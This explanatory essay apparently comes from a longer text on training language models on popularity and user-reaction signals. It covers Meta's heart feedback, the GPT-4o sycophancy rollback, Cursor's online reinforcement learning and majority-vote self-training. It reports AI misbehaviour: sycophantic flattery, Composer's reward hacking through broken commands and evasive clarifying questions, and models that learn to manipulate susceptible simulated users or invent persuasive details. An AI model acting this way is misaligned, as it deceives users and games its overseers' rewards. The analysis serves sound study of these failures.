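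A filter can improve a model on average and still narrow what it learns. Suppose 600 of 1,000 web pages are junk, 360 are clear explanations of popular subjects and 40 are manuals for farm machinery. A filter trained on popular forum answers keeps 100 pages, of which 94 are explanations, five are junk and one is a manual. The share of useful pages has risen from 40% to 95%, so a model trained on the same number of words should do much better on most tests. But manuals have fallen from 4% of the text to 1%, so the model will be trained on a quarter as much text about farm machinery as it would have been without the filter, a loss that an average over tests of general knowledge won't show.

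*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that no set of good examples can include every kind of good text. Li and colleagues' models did well on language tasks but less well on code and mathematics, which the researchers attribute to their focus on language. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that training on text with high classifier scores did not help a model learn low-scoring text faster. A model trained only on high-scoring explanations would therefore still have to learn about farm machinery from low-scoring manuals.

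Developers can limit the narrowing by ranking pages only against others on similar subjects. The Olmo 3 team did this by sorting web pages into 24 topics before ranking them by quality. This protects unusual topics but not unusual ways of writing about them. Developers can also filter less strictly. Reflection divided its English web text into 20 equal tiers by quality score and tested how many to keep. Keeping the top three worked best in its smallest experiments, and keeping the top six worked best in its largest, which suggests that the best share to keep grows with the scale of training. Reflection kept the top nine for Beam, a much larger training run.

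## Live tests and failures of training on user reactions

Forum votes can only select text that somebody has already written, but a company that runs a chatbot can train it on users' reactions. The company can then check the result with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one. Because the assignment is random, the test is good evidence of how the training changed users' behaviour. It doesn't show whether users were better off unless the company measures that separately.

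### Meta trains on hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do this for about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a training signal.

They chose hearts over thumbs partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to come back. A proportion of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-ups and 7% lower odds for thumbs-downs. These are correlations, and people who are fond of chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

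Next, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given the reply and up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They used a million examples and included extra replies with hearts, so that these made up 10% of the total. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user had liked it but not reacted.

Unlike an Arena vote, a heart involves no comparison with another answer. To see how much this matters, Han and colleagues took an older dataset of paired answers and threw away one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers.

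The classifier scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. It was even better at comparing whole models. The researchers had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts. The classifier's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested that version on users. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 would make the classifier useful for forecasting. However, Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to win hearts, so this result couldn't show how the classifier would perform once a model was trained to raise its score.

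Last, Han and colleagues trained the chatbot, starting from Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt. Depending on the prompt, the heart classifier, a reward model for helpfulness or a reward model for safety scored the answers. Training then made answers like the highest-scoring one more likely. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, then tested each with real users on at least a million prompts.

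| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | about 0.1% of replies | 9.7% more | 28% more |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. Its 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37%, and the interval for the smaller increase is 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one user can send many.

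Average helpfulness scores, which came from a reward model rather than users, fell by 0.07 (4%) and 0.25 (16%). The percentages mean little because the reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, in which scores have no natural zero and only the differences between them matter. These drops imply that raters would prefer the original chatbot's answer roughly 52% and 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but it contradicts the paper's summary of up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", because the version with 28% more hearts lost the most helpfulness.

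### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Both versions trained on hearts tended to close conversations, and they ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. When one user greeted the version with a weight of 0.1, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. Only the version with a weight of 0.3 repeated its farewells. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

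This happened because people are more likely to give hearts when a conversation is ending. Suppose the tenant gets a clear answer about her deposit, thanks the chatbot, and puts a heart on its goodbye message. She is grateful for the answer, but the heart is attached to the farewell. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The classifier therefore gave farewells high scores, and training made them more common, even when the user had given no sign of leaving. Each reward model had its own prompts, so a farewell scored for hearts didn't also have to score well for helpfulness.

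Farewells probably explain very little of the 28% increase in hearts, though. They appeared in about two more replies per hundred than before, so even if each one was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart, they would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the increase more likely came from the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

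The classifier was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues don't explain why, but their description of the data suggests a reason. Users gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, and someone who asks a chatbot for a legal deadline usually doesn't know it. A false answer that the user believes gets the same heart as a true one, so hearts give a classifier little information for telling them apart. Many hearts also came from emotional conversations, where there may be no factual claim to check.

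Hearts were also a poor guide to safety, because people seldom give one to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse. As a result, the classifier sometimes gave proper refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

They concluded that the classifier was probably useful only for improving tone or style, and that a company should use it to approve new models only alongside other checks. To stop the farewells, they suggested rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. They reported how the training affected hearts in the live test but not whether users returned more often, although they had chosen hearts partly because of their link with users returning.

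### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained on a similar signal in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as aiming to please users by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. In this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

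A made-up example shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. With 90% of the weight on the main signal and 10% on thumbs, the frank answer wins by 0.7 points. With a 60/40 split, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, even though the main signal still scores the frank answer one point higher. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

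The update then passed most of OpenAI's checks. It generally scored well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI lists thumbs reactions, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures it uses in A/B tests. A model trained to win thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, so the A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked.

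Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against favourable numbers, and it gave the numbers more weight.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

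### The version called HH

The *New York Times* report *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It describes how, by April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT. Engineers made many candidate versions of the update, kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. The winner was known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

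The report and OpenAI's own account agree on the main events but differ on several points.

| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the A/B test | The users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
| Testers' doubts | The model felt slightly off, but testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy | The team responsible for tone opened a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy |
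| Cause | Several changes that may each have contributed | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked |
| Version restored | An earlier one with more balanced responses | One called GG, from late March, which was also sycophantic |

On the last point, the reporters quote a public post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The report of the discussion channel relies on three unnamed employees. Their account may be compatible with OpenAI's, since people can discuss a problem without entering it in a formal test report, but it suggests the warning was more specific than OpenAI admitted.

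Neither account establishes how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain the update without that signal and compare the two versions, and it has published no such comparison. Meta's experiment is more informative because its versions differed only in the weight on hearts. It is also unclear how new OpenAI's thumbs signal was. The detailed account calls it an additional signal, while the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs feedback as one of the things OpenAI uses to teach its models.

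We also don't know that most users disliked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, who mocked the chatbot for replies like the one telling a user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. People who enjoyed the praise had less reason to post about it. HH may have stayed popular to the end, which would make it a better example of how a model can be popular without being good than if everyone had hated it.

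The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH can't have caused all of them, because it was fully available for only a few days. GG was the default before HH and again afterwards, until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

### Longer chats and return visits

Companion apps are meant to entertain, so their makers have more reason than most to treat engagement as the goal. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested several engagement signals against each other on the companion app Chai. They left the chatbot unchanged. It wrote four possible replies to each message, and a small reward model picked the one to send.

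One reward model was trained to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, another to predict whether the user would keep the reply rather than press a button for a different one, and a third to predict both. New users then chatted for 30 days with a chatbot that used one of these reward models or none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
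|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error in the last column are about ±4.5 points. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so a company that judged its chatbot by conversation length would have chosen the wrong version even commercially. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents longer conversations as leading to better retention. The paper reads like an unfinished draft, with "X%" in place of some results, so its smaller figures deserve some caution.

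*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar conflict among users of Zo, an earlier chatbot from Microsoft. People who had very long conversations with Zo had fewer of them, and people who came back most often had shorter ones. This is a correlation across users, whereas Chai assigned its versions at random.

Conversation length also depends on things other than the replies. Irvine and colleagues found that delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by about 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%. A conversation can also end because it succeeded, but Chai's simplest labelling scheme counted the last reply in every conversation as a failure, since the user didn't answer it. That scheme would have marked down a chatbot that gave the tenant the right deadline in one reply. Meta's hearts produced the opposite error by rewarding messages that end conversations.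 The testers who disliked HH thought it was too eager to keep conversations going.

### Clicks on advertisements

Meta has also trained a model on clicks. Facebook advertisers can enter the text of an ad and get suggestions for rewording it. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) collected past ads that had run with several texts but the same image, title and target audience. They paired the texts, labelled the one with the higher click rate in each pair as preferred, and trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the pairs. Thousands of people had seen each text, and because the rest of the ad was the same, a difference in clicks is more likely to be due to the wording than it would be between unrelated ads.

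AdLlama, the model they trained against this reward, tended to write overlong text, so they added a penalty for length. In a ten-week test in early 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had click rates 6.7% higher, at roughly 3.3% of views instead of 3.1%, though the 95% confidence interval for the increase is wide, from about 1% to 13%. Those advertisers also created 18.5% more variations of their advertisements, but not more advertisements, which suggests they liked AdLlama's text better.

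Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which they acknowledge are the true goal but are too rare to give a steady signal. A text that makes people curious could win clicks without selling anything. A higher click rate also doesn't show whether the people who clicked found something they needed or wasted their time. AdLlama learned only from earlier, human-written advertisements. If Meta trained later versions on clicks on AdLlama's own texts, as the researchers suggest, any trick that won clicks would have more chances to spread.

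### Accepted and lasting code

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trains on reactions that require some thought from its users. Its Tab feature suggests the next change to a program as the user types, and the user presses the Tab key to accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they used these decisions in 2025 to teach the model when to suggest nothing.

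In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total while seeing 21% fewer. This helps people who find bad suggestions distracting, even if the accepted code was no better than before.

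*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, a Cursor model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor collects users' responses, adjusts the model, checks it on standard tests, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. The new version was also 10% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied replies, given what Chai found about delays.

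Composer's training produced two clear cases of reward hacking. In the first, Cursor had discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a broken request to read a file. Because a broken command, unlike a failed task, could not lower the model's reward, training made broken commands more common on tasks where the model was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. In the second, the reward depended partly on the edits the model made, and the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. A question is sometimes the right response, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and Cursor had to change the reward to stop the model from editing less and less.

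Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to fool real users than to game a simulated test, and that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Their two cases show how much this argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. Cursor noticed the drop in editing because it could count edits, but a company can't so easily count the times a chatbot should have contradicted someone.

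### Which reactions come closest to benefit

Edits that remain in the code are probably the best of these signals, since a programmer can run the code, see it fail and remove it. But a bug can stay unnoticed for years, and a careless programmer may keep everything. Accepting a suggestion is weaker evidence because the programmer decides before running it, though most programmers know enough to judge a short piece of code. The tenant also reacts with a heart before she has written to her landlord, but she may know nothing about the law on deposits.

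A delayed measure of user reactions is useful only if it depends on how things turned out for the user. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But HH reportedly did well on daily return visits too. People can return to a chatbot because it flatters them, and experiments on sycophancy found that they may want to use an agreeable chatbot again.

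A company that treats heavy use as a sign of success may count people who are doing badly among its most satisfied customers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more.

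Negative reactions may be more informative than positive ones. OpenAI remarks that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Chai, 84% of star ratings were the maximum of four. Training a reward model to predict four-star replies did not clearly change conversation length, while training it to predict at least two or at least three stars increased it by 9% to 10%. Avoiding bad replies apparently mattered more than seeking the best ones. But users also dislike being refused or corrected, so a model trained only to avoid complaints could still become sycophantic.

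### Company policies after the rollback

After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks, promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. It said user feedback remained critical to its decisions, and it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

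Competition soon put pressure on this policy. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

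In a memo to staff a few weeks later, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and for OpenAI to top rankings like LM Arena. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, Tangermann takes this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if that led to more sycophancy. The quoted words don't establish this, because better use of user signals could also mean correcting for users' love of praise.

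OpenAI made a more explicit commitment about training in 2026. Its Model Spec is a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that, under this document, the company intends to optimize answers for the benefit of users, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders can't easily check an intention, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had already warned that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

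Under the promise, OpenAI also decides which time on the site is beneficial. In 2025 its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told *The New York Times* that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". By that standard HH succeeded, and only a separate test for sycophancy would have given OpenAI a reason to hold it back.

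## Laboratory training runs that reward popularity

OpenAI never publicly isolated the effect of its thumbs signal, but researchers can isolate such effects in a laboratory by training copies of a model that differ only in their rewards or training text. They have tried this with viral posts, messages chosen by simulated audiences, and the answers a model gives most often. In this section, quality means correct answers on tests or, for the simulated audiences, faithfulness to the source material.

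### Viral posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether training on viral posts makes a language model worse. They took a million public posts from Twitter, now X, and measured each post's popularity as the sum of its likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The viral set contained posts with a popularity above 500 and fewer than 30 tokens, while the control set contained posts with no reactions and more than 100 tokens. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, which is tiny for pre-training.

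They took four finished models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and trained copies of each to predict the next word of the viral set, the control set or a mixture. This kind of training can disrupt a model's ability to follow instructions, so they then fine-tuned every copy on the same 5,000 sample instructions and answers. They did the same with the original models, to make the comparison fair. These are the results for Meta's Llama 3 8B:

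| Share of viral posts in the training text | School science questions, with written reasoning | Finding information in long texts | Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 0% (all long, ignored posts) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| No training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |

The science questions come from the ARC-Challenge test. Training on the control posts lowered the model's score by five points, and training only on viral posts lowered it by 15 points more than that. When viral posts made up a fifth of the text, the score was barely lower than with control posts alone.

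Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models. On the same test, the gap between the viral and control versions was 6.7 points for the smallest model and about four for the other two. The personality results varied even more between models. On a multiple-choice test, Llama's psychopathy score was 2.2 before training, 39.7 after training on the control posts and 75.7 after training on the viral ones. The score for Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size, was at most 1.1 in all three conditions.

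Llama's gap on the science questions also shrank to 4.6 points when the researchers didn't ask for written reasoning. Much of the loss seems to come from the model skipping its reasoning, since the viral version answered without reasoning first in about three-quarters of its failures. Xing and colleagues tried training the model further on 50,000 sample instructions, but it still scored 17.3 points below the original.

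### Popularity or brevity

The viral posts were both popular and short, so Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with sets of posts that differed only in length or only in popularity. The figures show how much worse Llama did after training on the viral or short posts than after training on the corresponding control posts.

| What the two sets differed in | Science questions | Long texts | Risk on harmful requests |
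|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 10.0 | 16.9 | 28.6 |
| Popularity only | 16.6 | 13.7 | 6.4 |
| Both | 14.9 | 18.7 | 20.8 |

Popularity mattered more than brevity for reasoning, but brevity mattered much more for harmful requests. The training text did not include like counts, so the wording or subject of popular posts must explain the effect of popularity. The viral set contained more anger, negative sentiment and words like "I" and "me" than the control set, but the sets also differed in length, so these differences only hint at the cause. Repetition is an unlikely cause, because the control set contained nearly three times as many exact duplicates.

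Two extra controls make the effect of popularity look smaller. When the researchers trained Llama on the same amount of ordinary web text, its score on the science questions fell to 66.6. That drop is about half of the 20-point loss that followed training on viral posts, so much of the damage came from the training method rather than popularity. The researchers also trained it on randomly chosen posts. These did no more harm than web text on the science questions, but they lowered the score on long texts to 76.4, most of the way to the viral version's 71.0. Training on even ordinary tweets apparently makes a model worse at handling long texts, probably because tweets are short.

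The size of the effect also depends on how much each training step changes the model. At a tenth of the usual step size, the gap between the viral and control versions on long texts fell from about 19 points to four. Xing and colleagues trained one larger model, with 70 billion parameters, and its score on the science questions without written reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7. They had no control version of that model, so it's impossible to say how much of the fall the viral posts caused.

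All these runs come from one team and use one archive of tweets, and few companies would update a finished model on viral tweets alone. The result may not hold for other sites. A highly rated explanation on Reddit can run to several paragraphs, and filters built partly from such answers have improved models. The experiment is good evidence that many likes don't make a text good training material, but weaker evidence that popularity does harm in the data mixtures developers actually use.

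### Simulated customers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to write text that an audience would choose, whereas the Twitter experiment trained on text that people had already chosen. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience of 20 people, using a different biography for each.

Two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every message from a product description, a biography or an article. The simulated people commented on both versions and picked one, and the model was trained to imitate the version most of them picked. In a second method, the model also learned to predict their comments. The trained models then competed against the original models on 1,024 new products, candidates or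 stories.

The best trained models won 56.3% of the choices for sales, 54.9% for vote share and 57.5% for engagement. The abstract reports their percentage-point leads over an even split as increases of 6.3% in sales, 4.9% in vote share and 7.5% in engagement, although nobody actually bought anything or voted.

El and Zou measured the harm by having GPT-4o check each message for problems such as claims that the source material didn't support. The abstract reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, 22.3% more disinformation in elections and 188.6% more disinformation on social media. These are relative increases, and the first two come from different training runs than the gains the abstract lists with them. The table gives gains and harms from the same runs.

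| Task and model | Choices won against the original | Problem | Messages with the problem, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | Misleading product claims | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% |

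Misleading sales claims increased by about one message in a thousand, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the same messages. Disinformation on social media rose much more clearly, from about 17 posts to about 49. But when Llama had the same training on social media posts, its disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

The examples show how such errors can arise. One product description didn't give the material of a watch case, and a trained model called the case soft, flexible silicone. An article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model wrote that it had killed 80. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the audience saw only the two messages, not the description or the article. An invented detail could therefore win votes but hardly ever lose them, like the wrong deadline in the tenant's warm reply.

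Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 88 of 100 messages, and disagreed most often about whether a message encouraged unsafe behaviour. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. The trained models were again chosen more often, and misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric became more common. But on average, election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour became slightly rarer.

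Another limitation is that the study compared each trained model only with the same model before training, not with one trained on randomly chosen messages. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing might increase some errors no matter how the messages are chosen.

The gain in popularity seems to be real. In 925 choices between product descriptions, people preferred a trained Llama's 56.2% of the time, close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. Simulated audiences are therefore useful for predicting what people will pick, but people who can't see the source may be as easy to mislead as the simulated audiences are.

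An average can also hide harm to a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, some models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering by other models helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers designed some users to reward bad advice, so the study doesn't show how common such people are. But if 2% of users were susceptible, a company might miss the problem in an ordinary test, because it would expect only two conversations with such users in a random sample of 100.

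### A model's most common answer

Developers can also hold a vote without a real or simulated audience. They ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it writes, and count how often it gives each answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such votes to train a model without supplying the correct answers. The model answered each question 64 times. The researchers treated the most common final answer as correct and trained the model with a reward of 1 for each answer that matched it and 0 for the rest.

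The method worked very well in mathematics. The table shows accuracy on a hard American math contest (AIME 2024), a set of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA), before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
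| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved both on those questions and on tests it hadn't trained on. For comparison, they trained the same model on the true answers to MATH-500, and it did only slightly better.

Part of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. A smaller Qwen model's answers to the easiest problems shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 600, while its accuracy rose from 26% to 71%. The researchers cut answers off at 3,072 tokens, so the model may previously have run out of room before finishing. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that Qwen models are also known to improve when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness. The smaller gains for Llama may better indicate what the method can do for other models.

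### When the majority is wrong

A price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends 4% below where it started. Suppose a weak model is asked for the overall change ten times. It answers "no change", an easy mistake, four times, gives the correct answer twice, and gives four other answers once each. The four "no change" samples get a reward of 1 because their answer is the most common, and the two correct samples get no reward.

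He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens when training continues. If p is the share of samples that give the majority answer, fully training on one round of rewards changes it to

p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how far the developers let each round change the model. With k = 2, the shares in the example change like this:

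| Rounds of training | "No change" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 57% | 14% |
| 2 | 73% | 9% |
| 4 | 91% | 3% |

Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues proved that if the majority answer stays the same and its share rises at every step, the share approaches 100%, whether that answer is right or wrong. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging the model to try more varied answers, if all answers are treated alike, can keep the correct answer among the samples but can't move it ahead of a more common wrong one.

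This makes it puzzling that the method works on hard problems. Early in training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the individual rewards were still right because the model's wrong answers were scattered, so most of them differed from the majority answer and correctly received no reward. The 92% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because when the majority answer is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong.

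Wilson and colleagues have a better explanation, which is that training on one problem changes the same parameters the model uses for all the others. In typical training, where a single update combines the rewards from a hundred or so problems, a problem's own rewards account for less than 1% of the change in its answers. Rewards for correct answers tend to push the model in a common direction, towards better mathematics in general, while rewards for wrong majority answers push it in unrelated directions that mostly cancel out.

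They tested this by deliberately corrupting the rewards from true answers. On their scale, 1 means an update changes the model in the same direction as true answers would, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative number means the opposite direction. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the score stayed at 1. When they flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, the score fell to 0.29, and at 31% it fell to −0.13. A bias that is consistent across questions therefore does far more damage than the same number of random errors.

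Human voters' preference for long or reassuring answers is a bias of this kind, which suggests that adding more votes on more topics wouldn't remove its effect on training. The damage can still be small. When Wilson and colleagues also tested an ordinary reward model on the same mathematics answers, it scored 0.98, slightly but measurably below 1.

Even scattered errors did some harm over a whole training run. On the 500 competition problems, training on majority answers raised the accuracy of a single answer by about 24 percentage points, almost as much as training on true answers did. But the model had mostly learned to give its usual answer more often. The accuracy of the most common answer among 64 samples rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on true answers.

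### From agreement to collapse

If training continues long enough, the model can get the full reward without solving anything. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained one model on majority answers and another on true answers, using about 17,000 competition problems. Both models improved at a similar rate for the first few hundred steps. The model trained on majority answers peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the other kept improving. Agreement between the collapsing model's samples rose sharply just as its accuracy fell. After the collapse, it wrote what looked like random text, followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

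*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from training on science problems. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, after deriving the correct formula. All the samples agreed on 0, so all of them got the full reward. Training had taught the model to ignore the result of its work, even though it could still do the science.

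Better settings delay the collapse but don't seem to prevent it. He and colleagues varied four important training settings, and accuracy eventually fell in nearly every case. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps. But they found that training on small sets of questions could avoid it. This may explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small test sets, reported large gains while others saw their models collapse.

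Developers can limit the damage by testing the model on a small set of questions with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that this was enough to show when to stop training and keep the model at its peak. But the test has to be independent of the vote. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared training on majority answers with training on true answers. It found that agreement rose much faster with majority answers but without a matching gain in accuracy, so a developer who tracked only agreement would have picked the wrong method.

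### What agreement between samples is worth

Agreement is useful evidence when a wrong answer could take many forms and the model hasn't been trained to agree with itself. If a model does a long calculation 64 times and gets 408 on 50 of those tries, a slip is an unlikely explanation, because different slips would usually lead to different numbers. Like the jury theorem, this reasoning assumes that errors are independent.

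Samples from one model often break that assumption. They reflect the same training data and misunderstandings, so 64 samples are more like one person answering 64 times than like 64 people. With the price puzzle, the same tempting shortcut can produce a wrong answer in most of the samples. The risk probably grows with difficulty. When Zuo and colleagues trained a model separately on each of five difficulty levels, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. After training has rewarded agreement, high agreement is even weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because the model may have learned to repeat an answer whether or not it is right.

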